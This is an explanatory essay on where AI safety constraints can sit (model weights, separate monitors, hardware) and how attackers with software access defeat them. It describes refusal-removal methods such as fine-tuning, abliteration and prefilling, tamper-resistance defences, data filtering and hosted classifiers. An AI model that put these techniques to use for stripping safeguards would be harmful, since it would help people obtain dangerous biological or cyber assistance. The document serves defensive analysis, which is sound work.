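# Where to put safety constraints when an adversary may control the software

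## What it means for an attacker to control the software

A safety constraint is a limit on what an AI system or a machine may do or output. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen, and a robot may stop when a person steps into its path. Engineers can put a constraint in three places. The first is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes. The second is a monitor, a separate program that checks inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. The third is hardware and infrastructure outside the constrained software, such as a relay that cuts the current to a motor, or a network with no route to the internet.

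As long as nobody interferes, a developer can choose where to put a safety constraint based on cost and reliability. The choice matters much more when an attacker has software control, meaning the ability to run or change code on the computer that operates the model or the machine. The attacker can then change or remove any limit that consists of code or data on that computer. Which limits still work depends on which computer the attacker controls and what they can reach from it.

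### A language model and a warehouse robot

The developer of a language model can host it or publish it. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, defines a closed model as one that people reach only through the developer's own interface. The developer can update, restrict or withdraw a closed model, and can see who uses it and for what. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on, and nobody can recall it.

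A hosted model can have constraints in all three places. The developer trains it to refuse certain requests, monitors the text going in and out with a classifier (a trained model that sorts content into allowed and disallowed), and keeps the servers on a network that carries only certain traffic. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the trained refusals with the file, but decides which classifier and network restrictions, if any, to set up.

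The other system is a robot that moves pallets around a warehouse, with a language model as its planner. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes such robots as a loop. A planning module breaks an order into steps, a translation module turns the steps into commands that the hardware accepts, and the motors and grippers carry them out. Sensors then report the result to the planner, which corrects its plan. Suppose the planner and the translation software run on one onboard computer, and the robot also has a safety controller, a small separate computer with its own laser scanner that cuts power to the motors whenever someone comes too close. This system too has constraints in three places: the planner's training makes it refuse an order to ram a shelf, a program on the onboard computer caps the speed, and the safety controller stops the machine regardless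 of the order or the plan.

### Five kinds of access

An attacker with input access can only send the system text, images or other inputs. To attack the language model, they can type prompts or plant instructions in a web page that the model will later read. To attack the robot, they could give a spoken order, place a printed sign in view of the camera, or aim a laser at the scanner. They can't change the code, so they have to find an input that the existing system handles badly.

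Host access means administrator rights on the computer that runs the model or the robot software. On a hosted model's server, the attacker can switch off any classifier that runs there, change the standing instructions, and usually copy the weights, since the server needs them to run the model. On a robot's onboard computer, the attacker can discard the planner and send commands straight to the motors. Researchers have gained this kind of control over commercial robots from the Chinese company Unitree. The safety controller runs on a different processor, so host access does not include it unless the host can alter it through a connection between the two.

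Weight possession means holding a copy of the weights and being able to alter it. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, but an attacker has to steal the weights of a hosted model first. The holder can train the refusals away and run the altered model without a classifier. An attacker who downloads the planner used by the warehouse robot can study it at leisure for inputs that make it misbehave, but the robot keeps running the original until the attacker also finds a way to install an altered copy.

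Safety-engineering access is the ability to change the program, settings or updates of the protective device itself. For the robot, the technician whose laptop sets the stopping distance has this access. For the hosted model, the account that adjusts the classifier's threshold or releases its next version has it. Physical access lets the attacker touch, rewire or replace hardware, for example, by taping over the robot's scanner or connecting a server to a network that its operator had kept it off.

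An attacker can have some of these kinds of access without the others. A night cleaner has physical access to the robot but no password for anything on it. Someone running a downloaded model at home has weight possession, host access and physical access, but only on their own machine. Input access is not software control, but it can lead to it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents, which are language models that read files and run commands on a programmer's machine. By default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent, whether the model was following that user or a sentence someone else wrote in a file.

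Existing lists classify attackers differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by capabilities such as query access, model control, source code control, and control of training or test data. It leaves attacks on the platform that hosts the model to ordinary cybersecurity, so its list omits much of what an attacker with host access can do. Huang and colleagues sort attackers mainly by how much they know. Their "gray-box" attacker knows which language model plans for the robot and how to call it, but cannot access the motor controllers or hardware safety filters. However, knowledge does not always bring access, since an attacker can have read the safety controller's entire manual and still be unable to change its settings.

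### Rewrite, route around, deceive

Whether a constraint holds against a given attacker depends on whether that attacker can rewrite it, bypass it, or feed it false information. Training the refusals out of a model rewrites the constraint. Running a downloaded model without the classifier bypasses it, as does sending commands to the motors by a path that skips the speed cap. Phrasing a forbidden request so that it is classified as harmless feeds the classifier false information, so it runs unmodified but gives the wrong answer.

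*Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham's essay on why secure communication protocols fail, describes two old frauds that show how different the second and third can look in practice. In one, when a satellite television customer stopped paying, the broadcaster sent a message over the air telling the decoder to disable the customer's card. Pirates replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked the message. The constraint depended on that message arriving, and the same trick works on any stop command that has to pass through a computer the attacker owns.

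The other fraud relied on deception. A large British bank let its cash machines work offline by writing each customer's PIN, encrypted, on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine put a victim's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the victim's money, even though the PIN check ran every time and worked as its designers intended.

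An attacker with input access can try to deceive the scanner of the robot's safety controller with a laser. Host access on the onboard computer adds nothing if the controller has its own scanner and its own wire to the power relay. But if the two computers share a scanner to save money, and its readings pass through the onboard computer, an attacker with host access can falsely report an empty aisle. An attacker with safety-engineering access can rewrite the stopping distance, and one with physical access may be able to bypass the controller by putting a piece of wire across the relay.

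### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers have asked for more than fifty years how attackers might rewrite safeguards or route around them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James P. Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, dealt with computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Its central threat was a "malicious user" who has legitimate access and uses ordinary programming to subvert the operating system.

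It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by any program to use another program, a piece of data or a device. Its rules can be pictured as a table with a row for each subject *s* (a user or program), a column for each object *o* (such as a file or device), and the allowed operations in each cell *M(s, o)*. The monitor lets *s* perform operation *a* on *o* only if *a* is in *M(s, o)*. The difficult part is meeting three requirements: the system must always invoke the monitor, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely.

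An attacker can bypass a mechanism that the system does not always invoke. Anderson gave the example of GCOS III, an operating system for the HIS 635 computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran in a state where the hardware suspended this restriction. In 2026, Li and colleagues found the same fault in coding agents. They found that when an agent's file tool refuses to write a file, the agent can write it through the command line instead, because the check is built only into the file tool.

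If a constraint is not tamper-proof, an attacker can rewrite it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) describes how attackers did this on the machines of the time. They looked for a flaw that gave them supervisory control, then added to the operating system or temporarily replaced parts of it so that it granted unauthorised privileges. Maintenance was another way in, because the manufacturer supplied the updates and the Air Force could not show that nobody had hidden a "trap door" in one of them. In the terms used above, this is safety-engineering access.

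If the mechanism is too big to verify, it may contain a flaw that its owner has missed and an attacker will find. GCOS III and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines of professional code, compared with 0.01 per thousand in a 400,000-line NASA application that costs about $30 million a year. At these rates, the NASA application has about four bugs, while ordinary professional code of the same length would have 6,000 to 20,000.

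A mechanism small enough to verify still has to be verified. In 1978 Needham co-designed a protocol that let two parties establish each other's identity, with a core of three short messages. It took seventeen years for anyone to notice that a dishonest participant could impersonate one person to another by relaying the first person's messages. Adding the participants' names to the messages fixed the flaw. Proof is possible for some real software, and Li and colleagues point to seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers formally verified. Nothing comparable exists for neural networks. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that the case for their defences is largely that they have seemed to work. A constraint in the weights therefore fails the third requirement even without an attacker.

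A reference monitor protects much less against deception. Anderson assumed that the system had correctly identified its users, that the hardware worked, and that other measures protected the premises and the communication lines. Those assumptions were reasonable for a monitor that only needs to establish who is asking for what, but a safety constraint usually needs facts about the world as well. Huang and colleagues observe that "move forward" is a safe command in open space and a catastrophic one near a cliff or a person, so a robot's monitor has to rely on a sensor. The monitor can meet all three requirements and still let the robot drive into someone if the scanner wrongly reports an empty aisle. A language model's monitor has a similar weakness when it is itself a model, because it has to read the action it judges, and Li and colleagues point out that the agent being judged wrote that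 text.

Research on AI agents often assumes that the three requirements are met instead of showing that they are. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) adopts what it calls the standard threat model, in which the attacker can influence the instructions and data that reach the agent but cannot bypass or disable the monitor or change its policy. These assumptions are reasonable for studying an attacker who can only influence the agent's inputs, but each needs its own evidence when the attacker has access to the host.

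### Accidents and adversaries

Engineers separate safety, which concerns accidental faults, from security, which concerns an adversary who deliberately picks the worst case. Anderson and Needham call the two situations Murphy's computer and Satan's computer. In his foreword to the textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier describes the adversary as someone who makes things fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time".

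In 1972, Anderson judged that the operating systems of the time gave limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against deliberate ones. Security staff told his panel that accidental disclosure was rarer on shared computers than with paper documents. The systems' designers had assumed that any apparent violation would be a mistake, and had built controls to contain mistakes.

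A system's safety against accidents is no evidence of its safety against attacks. Suppose the robot has two scanners, either of which can stop it, and each fails at random in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years of continuous running. That figure applies only to chance failures. An attacker who can blind this model of scanner can blind both, so the second adds almost no protection, and the attacker will choose an hour when somebody is standing in the aisle.

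An attack and an accident may have the same physical result. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, notes that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same error in a laser scanner, and the same collision. It concludes that robot builders should analyse safety and security together. That seems right for the hazards and the remedies, but the probabilities still need to be treated separately, because engineers can measure how often accidents happen, whereas the chance of an attack depends on someone's access and intent.

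Conversely, a robot that is well protected against attackers can still be unsafe if a part fails. It might accept only commands with a valid cryptographic signature, have no open network ports and keep its safety settings locked, yet still injure someone because its only brake has worn out.

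## Safeguards trained into model weights

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far passes through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by large tables of weights, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Refusals are generated the same way as any other answer. When someone asks how to culture a pathogen, a model trained to refuse gives a high probability to an opening like "I'm sorry", and once those words are in the text, the most likely continuation is the rest of a polite refusal.

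During pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text and picks up much of what the text contains, including microbiology and hacking. Post-training then adjusts the same weights so that the model answers most questions helpfully and declines some. The finished file contains no list of forbidden subjects and no separate program that checks answers before they go out. It has nothing like Anderson's reference monitor, because the same computation produces both harmful answers and refusals.

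Post-training also seems to leave most of a model's knowledge intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities, and that a little more training can revive what the wrapper hides. So an attacker who wants dangerous help from such a model usually only has to stop it from refusing, rather than teach it anything.

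### Three ways around a trained refusal

An attacker with weight possession can retrain the model, edit it, or control the text that it continues from.

An attacker can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples the attacker picks. Each training step shifts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the example answers a low probability. If the examples pair harmful requests with willing answers, the probability of a refusal such as "I'm sorry" falls. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites several studies in which a few harmful examples were enough to break a model's refusals. Even harmless examples can weaken refusals, so a company that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records may weaken them by accident.

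Abliteration edits the weights directly. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in a safety-trained model's internal state largely governs whether it refuses. The internal state is the list of numbers, thousands long in a real model, that one layer passes to the next. Suppose it had only two numbers, so that every request was a point on a sheet of paper. The left-right position reflects what the request is about, and the height reflects how strongly the model treats it as something to refuse. Harmful requests average (3, 4) and harmless ones (3, 0). The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (0, 4), which points straight up. Abliteration alters the weights so that height no longer has any effect. The model then treats a question about pathogens at (5, 4) as if it were at (5, 0). It still responds to the subject of the question, because the 5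 is unchanged, but it no longer refuses.

Removing the refusal direction often does little other harm, although in a real model it is spread across thousands of dimensions and removing it could easily damage something else. When Kuo and colleagues abliterated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with eight billion weights, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68% to 67%. They also found that, in a smaller abliterated Llama model, the internal states for harmful and harmless requests still formed two distinct groups before the model began to answer. As it wrote, the states for the harmful requests it went on to answer drifted towards the harmless group, and it refused every harmful request whose states stayed apart. But it also refused several whose states had drifted, so treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification even here.

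Prefilling can bypass a model's refusals without changing its weights. The attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, phrased as agreement, and the model continues from there. Refusals normally come in the first few tokens, so a model whose reply already begins with agreement is likely to comply. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can do this, because they can enter the start of the reply as part of the input. A company that hosts a model can block prefilled replies.

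Fine-tuning and abliteration alter the constraint, while prefilling bypasses it. All three are more dependable than the cleverly worded prompts that an attacker with only input access must use, because none of them relies on deception.

### How well tampering works

Researchers long measured tampering in incompatible ways, with each team using its own attacks, test questions and budget. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks. Most of the attacks fine-tuned the model, including two that used harmless data to simulate accidental damage, and one disturbed the model's internal representations instead of its weights. The researchers ran 40 trials of each attack on each model to look for its most damaging version.

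Their main measure, StrongREJECT, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. A model that complies with everything but knows little is not much use to a criminal, so they counted a version of an attack only if the model lost at most 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Without that limit, searching for the highest harmfulness score lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

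With the cap in place, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its most damaging attack. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. For 14 of the 21 models, the most damaging attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with the prompt tricks people use to get round refusals. Plain fine-tuning was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 against 0.84, so an attacker doesn't need to pick the best method. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, but by less.

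These scores measure how readily a model complies more than how dangerous its answers are, because a specific, convincing answer can score well on StrongREJECT even if it is wrong. The 21 models were also small, with at most eight billion weights each. Hossain and colleagues ran a shorter trial on two larger models and found that size gave no protection. Under the most effective of the one or two attacks tried on each, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

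In November 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported results from a far larger model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, belongs to a class of models with about three trillion weights. The researchers tested it for the research organisation FAR.AI with requests for help in chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When asked directly, the model complied 0.3% of the time. When the researchers prefilled the opening of its answer with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The usual test, which counts refusals of direct requests, would miss this weakness and make K3.1 Pro look like one of the safer models.

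A fixed text that works on almost any request also lets unskilled people carry out the attack, because they can copy it once one skilled person has found it. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's report on another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that the developer cannot patch copies already downloaded, so the text keeps working on them indefinitely.

People can download models that others have already altered to refuse fewer requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported for the newsletter Transformer that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as abliterated or otherwise uncensored. In early October, the site took down an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The maker of the abliterated version had advertised it for cyberattacks.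 Another abliterated version from the same maker stayed up, and it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests in the maker's own tests.

The number of stripped models shows that removing refusals has become routine, but it is a poor guide to the number of criminals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine". There are lawful reasons to want such a model; security staff, for instance, may need one that will discuss malware. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves, but saw a difference between that and giving finished models to everyone.

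Developers also differ in how much effort they put into safeguards before release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3. The comparison also doesn't isolate safeguards in the weights, since a company that hosts its model can put classifiers around it. Better refusal training would have made GLM-5.3 harder to attack as published, but TamperBench results indicate that fine-tuning would still have defeated that training.

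### Training a model to resist tampering

Several groups have tried to make models keep refusing harmful requests even when an attacker has the weights. Two of the best-known methods, TAR and SEAM, train the model so that later harmful fine-tuning either fails or damages the model.

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, rehearses the attack. At each step of training, the developer makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy briefly on harmful data as an attacker would, and measures how harmful it has become. Then the developer adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will do better. If θ stands for the weights and *A*(θ) for the weights after an attack *A*, the quantity to minimise is

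E<sub>*A*</sub>[ *L*<sub>harm</sub>(*A*(θ)) ] + λ *L*<sub>retain</sub>(θ).

The first term is the average harmfulness loss over the simulated attacks, and it is low when the attacked model still prefers refusals to harmful answers. The second term keeps the unattacked model useful by penalising changes in how it handles harmless text, and λ sets its weight. The average covers only the attacks that the developer simulated, so it doesn't include attacks that train for longer or with bigger steps than those simulated.

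SEAM ties a model's harmful and harmless abilities together so that fine-tuning to improve the first ruins the second, rather than trying to make the model resist fine-tuning. Let *g*<sub>h</sub> be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *g*<sub>b</sub> the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. An attacker's training step of size η moves the weights by −η*g*<sub>h</sub>, which changes the loss on harmless answers by roughly −η(*g*<sub>h</sub> · *g*<sub>b</sub>). For an ordinary model, this change may be close to zero. SEAM trains the model to minimise the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which pushes them towards opposite directions. The product *g*<sub>h</sub> · *g*<sub>b</sub> is then negative, so each step towards harmful answers raises the loss on harmless ones and makes the model less usable. Two further terms in the training objective make harmful answers less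 probable to begin with and keep refusals fluent.

Both methods have done worse in other people's tests than in their designers'. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of the field by Casper and others, which found that papers on new defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers found resistance to several hundred at best. In TamperBench, the published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, from 0.88. It also scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against about 0.45 for the undefended model, and few people would choose to download a model that much weaker. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

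The size of the training steps also matters. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained a TAR model on biology that its developers had tried to suppress. With very small steps, accuracy on the test questions rose only from 0.29 to 0.31 in 510 steps. With steps five times as large, it passed 0.6 after about 126 steps.

The defences do better against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues tuned them to withstand a short fine-tuning run in which only a small share of the data was harmful. One defence, Booster, then cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After full-strength fine-tuning, however, harmfulness scores were still 0.82 or higher for every defence tuned this way. A developer might reasonably use such methods to protect customers who fine-tune a model carelessly, but not rely on them against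 anyone who means harm.

### Slowing retraining down

Rosati and colleagues propose SpecDef, a method based on the mathematics of training. It aims to make any further training so slow that the attacker gives up, without changing the model's answers, including its refusals.

Any weight matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a set of stretches along perpendicular axes, and another rotation. The stretch factors are its singular values. In the simplest case, a layer has one weight that doubles its input, so its only singular value is 2. SpecDef multiplies this value by a large number, such as 1,000, and inserts a compensating layer that divides by the same number. The original layer turns an input of 3 into 6. The altered layer turns it into 6,000, and the compensating layer, with a weight of 0.001, reduces that to 6.

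For a full matrix *W* = *U*Σ*V*<sup>T</sup>, with the singular values along the diagonal of Σ, SpecDef puts a larger set Σ̃ in place of Σ and adds the compensating layer *C* = *U*ΣΣ̃<sup>−1</sup>*U*<sup>T</sup>. Multiplying the two gives

*C* · *U*Σ̃*V*<sup>T</sup> = *U*ΣΣ̃<sup>−1</sup>Σ̃*V*<sup>T</sup> = *U*Σ*V*<sup>T</sup> = *W*,

so the pair computes what the original layer did. The developer runs this once before release. On ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it took less than 15 seconds.

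The attacker runs into trouble when they train the model. The compensating weight of 0.001 now receives an input of 6,000, so increasing the weight by just 0.001 doubles the output from 6 to 12. If the developer had inserted a plain layer with a weight of 1, its input would have been 6, and the same change would have moved the output by 0.006. The output is now 1,000 times as sensitive to this weight. The curvature of a squared-error loss, which measures how sharply the slope changes, grows with the square of that sensitivity, so it becomes a million times as large. Gradient descent, the basic training method, is stable only if its steps are small in proportion to the largest curvature anywhere in the model. The attacker therefore has to make the step size a million times smaller to keep the output from growing out of control. One step size normally applies to all the weights, so the weights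 in the rest of the model move a millionth as far at each step. Computers store weights with limited precision, so changes that small can be lost to rounding.

A better training method softens the blow without removing it. Nesterov's method is the best possible among those that use only gradients. For well-behaved (convex) losses, the number of steps *k* that it needs satisfies

*k* ≥ √(2*LD*²/ε) − 1,

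where *L* is the bound on the curvature, *D* the distance from the released weights to the ones that the attacker wants, and ε the error that the attacker will accept. If *L* grows a million-fold, *k* grows about a thousand-fold. The formula also shows why Rosati and colleagues chose to work on curvature. A developer could in principle increase *D* instead, but pretrained weights already lie close to good weights for most tasks, and earlier attempts to push them further away have not worked.

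All this assumes that the attacker trains the model without modifying it first. An attacker who understands the method can look for the rescaling and reverse it. In the example with one weight, they multiply 2,000 by 0.001 to get 2 back. A developer might hide the compensation better, but Rosati and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, including SpecDef, an attacker with enough knowledge can still restore fast training with a linear increase in the model's size. The attacker can use the same kind of rescaling as the defender, inserting layers that bring the inflated values down again. The cost of running the model grows only in proportion to its size, so it will not stop anyone who could afford to run the original.

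The theorem is useful because it proves that an attack can defeat the defence even if every known attack has failed, which testing alone could not show. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", in which developers want to prevent accidental misuse, from a "security regime", in which attackers are motivated. They offer SpecDef as a solution only for the safety regime, and conclude that protection in the security regime will have to come from methods that do something other than control the speed of training.

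### Attacks that skip the training

TAR, SEAM and SpecDef all focus on fine-tuning. But if the dangerous knowledge is already in the weights, the attacker may not need to train the model, and a defense triggered by training would never activate. Kuo and colleagues tested this by applying prefilling and abliteration to the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chat model, a version with SEAM and a version with TAR. They used harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset and had another model judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer and each version's MMLU score before any attack.

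| Version | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 13% | 20% | 85% | 68.0% |
| With SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 63.0% |
| With TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 47.4% |

SEAM makes the model refuse more often when nobody tampers with it, but abliteration almost completely defeats this safeguard. SEAM couples harmful and harmless abilities, and abliteration does not trigger this coupling because it does not move the weights along the gradient of the harmful loss. TAR resists abliteration better but lowers the model's MMLU score by about 20 points.

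The abliteration figures somewhat favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried many variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. With a single variant, chosen in advance based on its results on other requests, the success rate was 58% against SEAM and 6% against TAR. With ten variants chosen the same way, the rate against TAR rose to 15%. A real attacker can try as many variants as they like on their own computer, but they would have to sort the good answers from the bad.

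TAR's lead is also less secure than the table suggests. In another experiment with the same model and collection of requests but a different set-up, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time. Prefilling had little effect in these tests, but it defeated the safeguards of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kuo and colleagues used one simple opening and did not try to improve it, so their low figures for prefilling are weak evidence of what a better opening could do.

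They then tried rehearsing abliteration during training, as TAR rehearses fine-tuning. On Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, this cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but it also caused the model to refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it did not change the success rate of fine-tuning attacks. This kind of defence covers the attacks its designers anticipated, and an attacker can then choose a different one. Kuo and colleagues expect that robust protection will require removing the harmful knowledge, because training a model to refuse leaves that knowledge in place.

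### Leaving the knowledge out

One way to keep a model from revealing dangerous information is to leave that information out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well this works by removing material related to biological weapons from a body of text and training models from scratch on the rest. As a stand-in for the dangerous information, they used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on topics such as virology and genetic engineering. Its questions are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know.

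The filter had two stages because reading hundreds of millions of documents carefully would take too much computing power. A program first searched each document for words on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these words, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training set. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which ones actually dealt with the unwanted subjects. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training did.

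O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data. For a strictly filtered model, they removed every document the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining text and 9.36% of the text in a shorter final phase with more specialised material. For another model, they used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96% of that phase's text. The filtered models did poorly on the biology questions but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

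Then they attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of such text, a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards added after pretraining, which had given way within several hundred steps or fewer. The difference makes sense, because an attacker only has to uncover what an ordinary model learned in pretraining, but has to collect material on the missing subject and teach it to a filtered model.

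The tests stopped at ten thousand steps, and nothing suggests that a model can't learn the subject eventually. The attackers used 300 million tokens, about one for every 1,800 in the original training, and a government or a large criminal group could gather more. The models were also small and dated by 2026 standards. A far more capable model, which needs fewer examples to learn something new, may not resist for as long.

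A more immediate weakness of filtering is that the user can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had fetched it. Open-weight models increasingly come with such tools. A model that has never read about a pathogen can summarise a paper about it, and perhaps plan an experiment from it. Circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this and worked well with filtering. But none of the defences they tested, alone or together, stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then put the information in the prompt. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look up.

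A filter also can't find every dangerous ability, because some are skills rather than bodies of facts. Writing software that breaks into a computer takes much the same skill as finding bugs in order to fix them, so a developer who removed everything relevant would end up with a model that programs poorly. Moonshot AI attempted a compromise with Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities before publishing its weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says the company was unusually frank for a product launch in describing how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw).

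K3.1 Pro seems to have kept most of its general programming ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical coding tasks, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If the cut in hacking ability is real, FAR.AI's result matters less for hacking than it first appears to, because a prefilled opening can make the model willing but not more skilled. There are two reasons for caution. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which had already learned whatever its pretraining text contained, and abilities suppressed after pretraining have generally come back under fine-tuning. Kimi K3 was also an open-weight model, so anyone who wants the original hacking ability can use the older weights.

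### What lies beneath the refusals

If a model lacks dangerous knowledge, it doesn't much matter that an attacker can remove its refusals. OpenAI made this argument in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and others, describes how they tested what an attacker could do with the models before release. They removed gpt-oss's refusals and also fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it by trial and error on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a prepared system.

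The altered gpt-oss was less capable than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, which the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was perhaps marginally better at biology than other open-weight models, but did not substantially advance on what they could already do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a sounder way to judge a release than counting refusals. It assumes that the safeguards in the weights will fail, which the evidence supports, and measures what an attacker could then do with the model. But the result holds only for the model tested and for attackers no better than the testers. The comparison with existing open models also gets more permissive over time. If each developer shows only that its model adds little to what attackers could do with the last one, small increases can add up to a large one over a series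 of releases.

Open models have since improved considerably. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model from December 2025. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

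GLM-5.3 followed in September. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete exploits without human help. Five months earlier, Anthropic had restricted its own Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because of this ability. When Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3, it produced a working exploit for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, according to Stokel-Walker, and complied with every harmful request once they had removed its restrictions. The reassurance OpenAI could give about gpt-oss does not apply to a model like this.

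The gap has not closed everywhere. In a test by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. CAISI also notes that Kimi K3's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, so an attacker has no refusals to remove in that area. For a developer deciding whether to publish weights, a lag of some months mainly gives defenders time to fix flaws already found with closed models. The lag helps less in biology, where a vaccine or a new screening rule takes longer than a software patch.

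## Separate monitors and classifiers

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can use monitors in addition to trained refusals. Every request and answer passes through its machines, so monitors can check both and block whatever breaks the company's rules. Most of these monitors are classifiers, usually smaller language models.

### One request through a hosted system

Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot how to culture a dangerous bacterium. The request reaches the company's servers with the user's account details attached. Software first checks whether the company has suspended the user and whether it has verified them as, say, a microbiologist, which may determine how strict the later checks are.

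An input classifier reads the request and the conversation so far. It can block the request before the model writes anything, but it has to predict what the model would say. If the request gets through, the model reads the same text and may refuse. If the model starts to answer, an output classifier reads the words as they appear and can cut the answer off. It can evaluate the actual answer, but the user may already have seen the first lines.

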